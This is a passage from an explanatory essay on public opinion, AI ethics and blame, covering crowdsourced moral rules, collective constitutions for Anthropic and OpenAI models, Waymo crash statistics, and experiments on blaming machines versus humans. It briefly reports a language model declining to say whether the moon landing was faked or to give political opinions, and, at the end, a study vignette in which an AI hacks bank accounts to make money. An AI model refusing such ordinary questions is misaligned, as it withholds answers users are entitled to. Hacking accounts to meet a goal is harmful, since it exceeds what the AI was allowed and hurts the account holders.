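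Both sides therefore agree about status. Their disagreement about age is unresolved, and both methods have flaws. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have kept the answers close to those choices. Bigman and Gray's option to treat people equally sounds nicer than the alternatives, which may have led more people to choose it.

A deeper objection is that even a good survey of what people think can't establish what is right. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine "useless" for this reason and thought it outrageous to let individual preferences determine whom a car kills.

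The researchers reply that they never proposed this. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team says that nobody should turn the answers directly into policy or code, but that experts might use them as a tiebreaker when they disagree. The German commission, for example, allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and it is hard to see how an engineer could follow both rules. In *The Moral Psychology of AI*, members of the team say they are agnostic about whether to move the rules towards public opinion or persuade the public to accept them. Either way, they argue, policymakers need to know what people find acceptable, because people may otherwise refuse the technology.

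This answers Harris but gives up much of the moral view. If opinion matters because people may refuse to ride in the cars, the practical view already covers it. Only the tiebreaker gives public judgement any moral weight, and one still has to explain why public judgement should break a tie.

### Only considered judgements count

A more careful version of the moral view gives authority only to considered judgements, those that a person keeps after learning the facts and hearing the arguments on other sides. It goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 described a method now known as reflective equilibrium. A thinker compares judgements about cases with general principles and adjusts each until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues adapt this for policy, using the public's judgements in place of one person's. Their collective reflective equilibrium works roughly as follows:

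1. Researchers collect the public's judgements, through large surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries.
2. They screen the answers. They throw out those that depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions, and check that respondents understood the issue, had time to think and represent the population. Where they can, they compare what people say with what people do.
3. A group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and lay people gathers the serious moral theories and any relevant guidelines.
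4. The group checks which theories support each public preference. More support from different theories gives a preference a stronger claim, and the group drops a preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is.
5. The group recommends a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process.

Unlike Rawls's thinker, the group doesn't try to improve the theories. It only needs a policy that people with different theories can accept.

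In the Moral Machine experiment, for example, the public strongly preferred that a car spare a child over an old person. Savulescu and colleagues think this preference passes the screening fairly well, because it held across demographic groups and among visitors who saw only pictures. People also act as if age matters when they allocate organs for transplant. Bigman and Gray's findings make the screening harder to pass. A cautious researcher would probably run another survey, with a neutrally worded option to treat both equally, before going on.

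If the preference survives, the group turns to the theories. Followers of Kant hold that equal human dignity makes it wrong to trade one person's rights for another's benefit, and the German rule against considering age reflects this. Utilitarians, who want the most well-being overall, would usually save the child, who has more life ahead. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they didn't know which person they would be. They would probably favour the child too, but perhaps not when the difference in remaining life is small. Participants in the one-versus-five experiment also chose between two infants with different life expectancies. They favoured the infant who would live much longer, but mostly preferred a coin toss when one would live 40 years and the other 41.

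Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a policy might therefore count large differences in age and ignore small ones. The car would save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They leave the details to further deliberation. Sex is much easier to settle. All three theories reject it as a reason to save anyone, so the policy would disregard the public's preference for saving women.

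The method is weakest when the theories disagree. Counting two theories against one is a poor answer to a Kantian, who objects that a majority may not trade away someone's rights. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for handling a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later account of the method, Savulescu says it is still unclear how to decide whether the theory or the intuition should give way.

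The arguments for the moral view also conflict over screening. Someone who treats judgements as evidence should be glad to lose the biased ones, but someone who thinks that everybody at risk deserves a say will ask who gave the screeners the right to discard anyone's. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that the procedure can produce more legitimate policy than a referendum, because a yes-or-no vote hides people's reasons and lets a majority override everyone else. That may persuade people whose views survive the screening, but those whose views are discarded would at least have had a vote in a referendum.

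### Turning public answers into rules

A machine needs a rule it can apply to new cases, and even a considered judgement about one case doesn't provide one. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to derive such rules from judgements. Experts pick the values that conflict and write dilemmas about them, and members of the public say what the machine should do in each. A learning program then searches for a rule that fits all the preferred choices and none of the rejected ones. It starts with a rule that allows everything and tightens it step by step. The result is code for the machine and a matching policy that people can read.

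Their simplest example is a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the robot can accept this or call the doctor. The researchers score each action on how well it prevents harm, benefits the patient and respects the patient's autonomy, and subtract one action's scores from the other's. In their illustration, the robot should call the doctor if either of these holds:

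- calling scores at least 1 point better on preventing harm; or
- calling scores at least 2 points better on benefit and no more than 1 point worse on autonomy.

Suppose the medicine only relieves symptoms, so refusing it does no harm. If calling scores 2 better on benefit and 1 worse on autonomy, the robot calls. If calling instead scores 2 worse on autonomy, the rule no longer supports it.

A rule like this is easier to inspect and argue about than values a machine has absorbed from millions of examples. The researchers also applied the method to 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, using about 15,500 answers from some 1,200 visitors. But the program only summarises the answers it receives. If the public is prejudiced, the rule will include that prejudice, unless the experts kept the feature people are prejudiced about out of the dilemmas. The experts have to filter at the start, whereas in collective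 reflective equilibrium much of the filtering comes after the public has answered.

### What AI laboratories have tried

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early experiment in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides how a language model answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to write principles and vote on them. The sample reflected the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never come across generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

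To keep a majority from imposing its views, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. One supported by everyone in one group but only 40% of the other would score 0.40.

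The researchers chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and not on moral grounds.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political questions, however, the public model's answers matched Americans' opinions less well, by two to three percentage points, across the political spectrum. The researchers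 think this is because it more often refused to give an opinion.

So public input changed the model in ways that mostly fit what people had asked for. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring only partly answers that concern. It gives a minority a veto if the minority is large and distinctive enough to form its own voting group, but with only two groups, most minorities are not.

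OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took a different approach in August 2025. It already had a Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A model ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

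People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, partly with the help of an AI model. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

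OpenAI changed the document but reported no test of whether its models then behaved differently. It also did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough. In fairness, participants had judged single answers, while OpenAI's reviewers had to consider dangers that no single answer shows, such as political persuasion on a huge scale. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

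Neither company asked people whom to blame when a model causes harm, or what the company would then owe the victims. Each company also controlled how the public took part. Anthropic's researchers decided which statements were relevant and set the cutoff for including them. OpenAI picked the prompts, reviewed the proposals internally and was least willing to change the rules that rank highest in its Spec. This falls well short of the independent process that Lima and Cha had in mind, but both companies published their data, so outsiders can compare what the public asked for with what the companies adopted.

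## The harm-reduction view: developers should follow measured harm, not blame

Supporters of the harm-reduction view think that a death is equally bad whether a drunk driver or a software error causes it, so developers should release whichever system leaves the fewest people dead or injured. If a developer delays a safer system or makes it worse to avoid blame, people die who could have lived. Blame is a poor guide to this decision because people can agree on who was at fault for one crash without knowing whether the next million miles will be safer with or without the system.

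Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that the public applies a double standard and that people die because of it. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, notes that local news covered driverless taxis stalling in a San Francisco power cut, although nobody was hurt. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and most of those deaths get no such coverage. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a surgeon who compares the situation to a drug trial. Doctors stop a trial early if the drug works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo, and the surgeon thinks the case for driverless cars is now just as clear. The comparison is a bit generous, because researchers in a trial decide at random who gets the drug, whereas a robotaxi company chooses where its cars drive.

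One objection is that a company is responsible for the deaths it causes in a way that it isn't for deaths it fails to prevent. Suppose a robotaxi fleet would cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 40. Some of those 40 people would have survived without the fleet. But nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and if the fleet lowers everyone's risk, every resident has a reason to want it. This reply works only if everyone's risk falls. If passengers became much safer but cyclists died more often, the cyclists could fairly object, even if total deaths fell.

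### The cost of delay

A rough estimate of what a delay costs needs only four numbers:

**deaths from delay = yearly deaths × share of driving replaced × reduction in risk × years of delay**

About 39,000 people a year die on American roads. Suppose, using invented figures, that driverless cars would replace 10% of driving and be 50% less likely than human drivers to kill someone. They would prevent 39,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1,950 deaths a year, so a five-year delay would lead to 9,750 more deaths.

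The company might use those five years to make the car 60% safer than human drivers instead of 50%. The better car would prevent 2,340 deaths a year, 390 more than the first one. At that rate, it would take 25 years to offset the 9,750 extra deaths during the delay. If the first car would have improved just as much while on the road, the better car would never offset them.

This simple version assumes that people start using the car all at once. In practice, a new technology spreads over decades, and a five-year delay pushes back every later stage by five years. In the long run, the loss equals five years of benefit at the final level of use. If driverless cars end up doing 80% of the driving at 80% less risk, they would save 24,960 lives a year, so the delay would mean about 125,000 more deaths. But most of these deaths would come long after the decision, and by then human-driven cars may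 be safer as well.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a fuller version of this calculation at RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The user enters assumptions about:

- how much people will drive, and whether driverless cars will make them drive more;
- how quickly driverless cars spread, and how far;
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older ones can be upgraded;
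- how much safer human-driven cars become.

The model then estimates yearly deaths with and without driverless cars. It makes no prediction about which assumptions are right.

A companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the report's 500 scenarios, and waiting never saved more in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example in which cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer, become 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000, even though buyers then adopt them faster.

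Kalra thought the right moment to release a self-driving car was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, since a crash might cause a backlash that stops the whole industry. Suppose, using the invented numbers above, that releasing the 50% safer car now risks a backlash that keeps all such cars off the road for ten years, and that waiting five years removes the risk. The backlash would lead to 19,500 extra deaths and the wait to 9,750, so releasing now saves more lives on average only if the chance of a backlash is below one in two. Even someone who cares only about measured harm therefore has to predict public anger, as the practical view recommends.

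(Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle start-up at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the report.)

### Waymo's safety record

In 2017 Kalra also said that nobody yet knew how to show that a driverless car had reached a given level of safety. The evidence is now much better, and most of it comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had about 182 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the 1,023 or so that Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the expected 58 or so.

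The reduction varies with the type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
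| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, and Waymo counts them even though another driver probably hit the Waymo in most of them. Koopman points out in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that some people want to count only crashes in which the robotaxi was at fault, and that "no fatal crashes" is a very different claim from "no at-fault fatal crashes". On the harm-reduction view, every crash should count, because a company that tracked only the crashes it could be blamed for would have little reason to find out whether its cars brake in ways that get them hit from behind.

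Waymo builds the human baseline from crashes that drivers reported to the police in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and divides their number by the miles people drove there. It then raises the injury figure, because the US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in a study covering 56.7 million miles.

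In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report even the slightest bump, while ordinary drivers often report nothing. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over 50 million driverless miles. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

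The two analyses agree that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers but use very different baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains some of this difference, and its focus on the busiest districts probably explains much of the rest. The choice of baseline doesn't account for the whole result, because Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, 55% below the human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. This comparison is rough because the cities and years differ, but it favors human drivers by leaving out the injury crashes they never reported.

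An important caveat for the harm-reduction argument is that nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues say this biases the statistics but is arguably also a real benefit, unless empty robotaxis add a lot of traffic. Waymo responds that airbags, which fire whether or not anyone is in the car, also went off in 82% fewer crashes.

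The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Because so few are expected, Waymo does not yet report deaths separately. The delay calculation counts deaths, so for now anyone who applies it to Waymo has to assume that deaths fall about as much as injuries do.

Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate with cyclists 19% higher than human drivers', but this rested on three crashes and could easily be chance. Waymo's newer figures are more reassuring, with an 86% reduction in cyclist injuries. They also support the claim that the cars lower the risk for every main group of road users, and the argument about the imaginary city depends on that claim.

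The results may not hold on freeways, in snow or for other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors do not share their mileage, so nobody can work out their crash rates. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is the right standard for estimating how a city's injuries will change if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers, but a careful, sober driver who switches to a robotaxi will gain less. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurance trade association is still asking for data on the causes and costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

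Waymo's record also weakens an assumption in the RAND reports. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that driverless cars could improve quickly without widespread use. After only 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year, Waymo's researchers found that its cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. So a developer may not have to choose between selling a barely safer car to everyone and waiting for decades. It can run a small fleet, measure the harm, and expand if the results are good. But even when Kalra and Groves assumed that cars could improve quickly without widespread use, they found that waiting was at best about as good as releasing barely safer cars.

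### Slovic and Sunstein on public fear

People remain afraid of robotaxis despite these good numbers. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that besides the number of deaths, people's sense of danger depends heavily on dread and on how new and poorly understood a risk seems. Dread is stronger for risks that people can't control, didn't choose or associate with catastrophe. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings closely followed expected deaths, put it twentieth. Robotaxis are new and their passengers can't control them, so people probably fear them more than their crash rates justify.

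The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks fear of this kind often misleads people. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when people can vividly picture a bad outcome, they think about how bad it would be and hardly notice how unlikely it is. He cited an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee on what people would pay to avoid various risks. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If people think about robotaxi crashes in the same way, cutting the number of crashes by 90% may do little to calm them.

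Publicity probably makes this worse. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman expects people to judge each crash by asking whether they would have avoided it themselves. Most drivers think they are better than average, so they will often answer yes. They never see the crashes that they would have had but the robotaxi avoided.

Slovic draws a different lesson from the same research. He argues that ordinary people sometimes lack information, but their idea of risk is broader than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether people can control a risk, whether they consented to it, and whether those who bear it also get the benefits. In one of his studies, people estimated that nuclear power would cause the fewest deaths in an average year but still rated it the riskiest technology. Their rating can't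 have come from overestimating deaths in an ordinary year, though it may have come partly from exaggerating how bad an accident would be.

Sunstein doubts that the public's view is this thoughtful, and cites some of Slovic's own findings as evidence. Slovic and colleagues had found that people who read about a technology's large benefits then judged its risks to be lower, although they had read nothing new about them. This looks more like a general feeling for or against the technology than a careful weighing of consent and fairness. In 2006 Slovic, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others replied in *Fear of Democracy* that people's views on risk express their cultural values, and that experts who dismiss these views as mistakes are taking sides in a political dispute. Sunstein answered that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual errors.

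People object to robotaxis for different reasons. A pedestrian who fears them because they supposedly hit more pedestrians is wrong about Waymo, and the remedy is better information. Another may know the crash rate and still object that a company is testing its product on streets where nobody agreed to it. Repeating the crash rate doesn't answer that objection. But the objection is weaker than it first seems, because pedestrians never agreed to share the street with drunk drivers either. If robotaxis lower a risk that people already bear without their consent, their lack of consent doesn't seem to justify keeping the higher risk. It seems a better argument for giving them a say in where the cars go and what the company must disclose.

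### Harms that crash rates miss

A robotaxi can also cause harm without hitting anything. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation based on police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos. CNN found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly blocked emergency crews, failed to yield to pedestrians, or drove into construction zones and flooded streets. Police officers spent time helping stalled cars and checking on passengers who had fallen asleep. Waymo replied that such incidents happen in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

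Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, divide autonomous vehicle safety into road safety, which concerns how the car moves, and community safety, which concerns everyone a ride affects, inside or outside the car. They worked on passenger safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft and now work for firms that stress safety, so they have some stake in the distinction. It is still useful, because a car may have a perfect crash record for a trip on which it stopped at night and left its passenger stranded on a street where someone was threatening them.

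Defenders of the harm-reduction view can accept all this and ask for a fuller count. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. To cancel that benefit, blocked ambulances and similar incidents would have to do a comparable amount of serious harm. The incidents CNN reported don't suggest harm on that scale, but nobody seems to have measured it. If an ambulance arrives four minutes late and the patient dies, the death will not appear in any crash database. Human drivers also block ambulances, and there is no baseline for how often they cause incidents like these.

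Averages also don't show whether failures happen together. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but thousands of robotaxis run the same software and may fail at once, as the San Francisco power cut showed. If ten cars stall at one junction during a major fire, people could die, whereas ten stalls spread over a year are a nuisance. The rate per million miles would be the same in both cases.

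These harms also fall on different people from those who benefit. A passenger chooses and enjoys the ride, while the person waiting for the ambulance may never have used a robotaxi. In an interview with John Stossel for Reason, the New York state senator Luis Sepulveda opposed robotaxis because they could put more than 100,000 people out of work, and did not accept that a human driver would be worse than the machine. Stossel replied that politicians who slow the cars down have blood on their hands. Sepulveda raised the kind of objection that Slovic thinks experts overlook, since taxi drivers would bear much of the harm while most of the benefit went to other people.

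A developer that wanted to count every kind of harm would have to decide how many lost jobs or stranded passengers are as bad as one serious injury. It can measure how often each harm occurs but not how much each one matters, so even a developer that ignores blame has to get those weights from somebody's moral judgement.

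## Do people blame machines more than humans for the same failure?

Slotkin believes that people tolerate the deaths human drivers cause but condemn driverless taxis for stalling in a power cut. These events are very different, and vignette experiments allow a more direct comparison between a person and a machine that make the same mistake. Their results conflict, but less so after separating cases where only the machine failed from those where a human also failed.

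### Crashes with a single driver

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people six stories in which a driver made a mistake and crashed. The driver was either a person or a self-driving car, and the situation was either simple or complex. They blamed the car more than the human driver, and blamed both less when the situation was complex.

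Some situations are harder for a human driver than for a machine, and others are the reverse. A drunk person who jumps into the road gives a human driver almost no time to react, but a computer may cope. A stationary vehicle that can be passed only by illegally crossing the centre line is easy for a person but may be hard for a machine. Franklin and colleagues included novel situations like the stationary vehicle in a second study, with 317 people. Participants blamed the car more than the human driver in these situations, whereas they would have blamed it less if they had made allowances for what machines find hard. They also blamed the car more in complex situations, but the result for simple ones was inconclusive. The type of situation affected blame much more than the type of driver did. Average blame fell from about 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex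 ones.

Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes similar experiments by Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues on partly automated cars. Participants assigned more blame, thought the victim deserved more compensation, and rated the crash as more severe when the automation caused it than when the human driver did. Judges may react the same way. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) found that judges considered identical injuries more serious when a self-driving car had caused them.

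In the largest of these experiments, people blamed the self-driving car slightly more at first, but the difference disappeared once they learned more about the crash. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, told 2,647 people that either a self-driving car or a human taxi driver had hit another car at a busy junction and injured its driver. With most of the details left out, people gave the self-driving car 64 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 60. They then learned five more facts: whether the self-driving car or taxi driver had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. The researchers chose at random whether each fact was favourable or unfavourable. Average blame rose to 73, with no difference between car and human.

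People were harsher on the car only while they knew very little. This is a problem for developers in the first hours after a crash, when the public usually does know very little, but it also suggests that the gap needn't last. The company behind the car, however, still got more blame after people had heard all the facts. They gave the taxi company 68 points of blame when the car drove itself and 35 when the company employed a human driver. They gave the car's programmer 71 and the human driver's instructor 21. Even the injured victim got slightly more blame for colliding with a self-driving car, 26 points against 21.

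Stojilović and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and others, in which people blamed the automated car more in five of six kinds of incident. The exception was a car that passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of it. Zhang and colleagues thought only a human driver could have worked out from the stopped bus that people might step into the road. If that explains the result, their participants sometimes allowed for what a machine can't understand, whereas Franklin's did not.

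People may blame a self-driving car even when it did nothing wrong. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* examines crashes in which the self-driving car was not at fault. People focused on the passenger's lack of control and spontaneously imagined versions of the event in which the passenger had more. Someone who imagines the passenger grabbing the wheel in time has a reason to fault the car, even if another driver ran a red light.

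### Crashes in which a human and a machine both err

Most automated cars on the road still need a human driver, so many crashes are joint failures, to which both the human and the machine contributed. In these cases, people tend to blame the human more than the machine.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues used stories that all ended in a pedestrian's death. Each car had a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who monitored and could override the primary driver. The primary driver was the human in some stories, as with Toyota's Guardian system, and the machine in others, as with Tesla's Autopilot.

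When only the secondary driver erred, by swerving off a safe course, people blamed that driver heavily and hardly cared whether it was human or machine. When the primary driver failed to swerve and the secondary driver failed to step in, people blamed the human more. Awad and colleagues found this in all five of their studies, but the size of the gap varied a great deal:

| Version of the joint failure | Participants | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
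|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 786 | 16.9 |
| Basic story, repeated | 382 | 17.5 |
| The car hits five people instead of one | 389 | 3.6 |
| Story told as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

In the national sample, which is the best guide to American opinion, the gap was under three points. Its direction was consistent, though, with 33 of the 40 demographic groups blaming the human more.

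The gap seems to come from leniency towards the machine. In the first study, the machine that was steering got 68 points when its monitor was another machine but only 57 when its monitor was a human, although it had done the same thing in both cases. Awad and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient with carmakers after joint failures, and suggest that federal safety rules may have to make up for it. The Florida jury's decision to give George McGee two-thirds of the fault and Tesla one-third fits their prediction but is weak support for it. McGee was reaching for a phone at the time, so an unbiased jury might have divided the fault the same way.

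People also blame drivers for crashes they could hardly have prevented. *A Theory of Blame* implies that drivers should get less blame when they are less able to prevent a crash. But in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the responsibility on the driver even though they accepted that the driver had become less aware and less able to intervene, in some cases only because the driver's mind had wandered. Earlier studies had found that people shift responsibility to the car or its maker when the car has no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override it. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, a study of 396 people, similarly found that people put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

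This gives carmakers an uncomfortable incentive to include a steering wheel that nobody could realistically grab in time. The wheel would not make the car safer, but it may still move blame from the company to the driver.

This leniency applies to blame but not to credit. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people judged a human driver and an AI assistant. When the assistant was active and the car crashed, they held the human much more responsible than the assistant, but when the car didn't crash, they held the two equally responsible.

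### Judging humans by intentions and machines by outcomes

People also judge machines less harshly for discrimination. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites research by Bigman and colleagues in which discrimination by a human caused more moral outrage than the same discrimination by an algorithm.

The researcher César Hidalgo has proposed a rule that might explain why machines come off worse in accidents and better in cases of discrimination. Hidalgo describes the research behind it in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. Hidalgo's team ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans reacted to an event, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave or a failure to warn a coastal town of a tsunami. The responsible party was either a human or a machine. The team then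 looked at how well people's ratings of harm and intention predicted their ratings of moral wrongness. When a human had acted, wrongness depended on harm and intention multiplied together. When a machine had acted, it depended almost entirely on harm. In simplified form:

**wrongness of a human's act = harm × intention**

**wrongness of a machine's act = harm × a constant**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm runs from 0 to 10, intention runs from 0 to 1, and the constant for machines is 0.5. Digging up the grave does 6 points of harm, and a human operator who didn't know it was there scores 0.1 for intention. The wrongness score is then 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 for the human and 6 × 0.5 = 3 for the machine. Rejecting qualified women for a job also does 6 points of harm, but a manager who seems to do it on purpose scores 0.9 for intention and therefore 5.4 for wrongness, while a hiring algorithm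 still scores 3. For the same harm, the machine gets the higher wrongness score only when the human's intention score is below 0.5.

This matches the separate cases in Hidalgo's *How Humans Judge Machines*, where people forgave humans more readily than machines for accidents but judged humans a bit more harshly when fairness was at stake.

The rule fits joint failures less well. Neither the human nor the machine intends to kill the pedestrian, so the rule predicts that people will condemn the machine more, but Awad and colleagues found that they condemned it less. One could keep the rule by assuming that a driver who fails to watch the road seems careless, which people treat almost like a bad intention, and that people condemn the machine less because the human did part of the harm. But two machines also share the harm, and people judged those more harshly.

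Stojilović and colleagues tested the role of intention more directly, by varying it at random instead of asking people how intentional an act seemed. Telling people that the crash was intentional raised blame for the human by 12 points and for the self-driving car by 6. Hidalgo would expect a difference in this direction, but the researchers considered it negligible, and people clearly did take the car's "intentions" into account. This isn't a decisive objection to Hidalgo, because Hidalgo's participants rated wrongness, which depends more on intention than blame does.

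An experiment about drone strikes gives Hidalgo's rule some support. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants judged a decision either to launch a strike on terrorists, endangering a child, or to cancel it and risk an attack. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for both. Perhaps people think a pilot has reasons for launching, such as loyalty to commanders, but don't think a drone does.

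### Rival explanations

Franklin and colleagues found evidence against a simpler explanation, that people expect more of machines and are therefore more disappointed when they fail. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2024) puts this kind of explanation in its title, but Franklin's participants thought a mistake more likely when the machine was driving. People may still demand more of a machine than they expect from it, as a parent may demand punctuality from a child who is always late. People who trusted self-driving cars more did blame them slightly more, but this is weak evidence.

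Liu's team suggests instead that crashes caused by automation may evoke stronger negative feelings, and anger is known to increase blame. This would explain why people, even judges, see the same injury as more serious when a machine causes it, but not why people are calmer about discrimination by an algorithm than by a human.

Control is the most promising explanation of how people assign blame for joint failures. If people hold responsible whoever seems free to have acted otherwise, they will see a machine working with a human as the human's tool. When a machine acts alone, there is no human operator to take the blame. Consistent with this, people blame the same machine more when a story calls it an "autonomous robot" rather than a "machine". But control can't easily explain why people blame a car acting alone more than a human acting alone, since the human surely has at least as much control.

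The extra blame may also be a response to companies rather than machines. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Valerie Hans, who found that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. A self-driving car always has a company behind it, whereas the human driver in most vignettes is a private person. Awad and colleagues found that people gave the car and its maker similar ratings, so some participants who blamed "the car" may have been blaming the company.

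These explanations are compatible, and none fits every result. There is fairly good evidence that people judge machines and humans by different standards in joint failures, but it is still unclear why.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little supervision and chooses many of the steps itself, which makes it harder to treat as a mere tool. Carro and Lagnado asked 50 people about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

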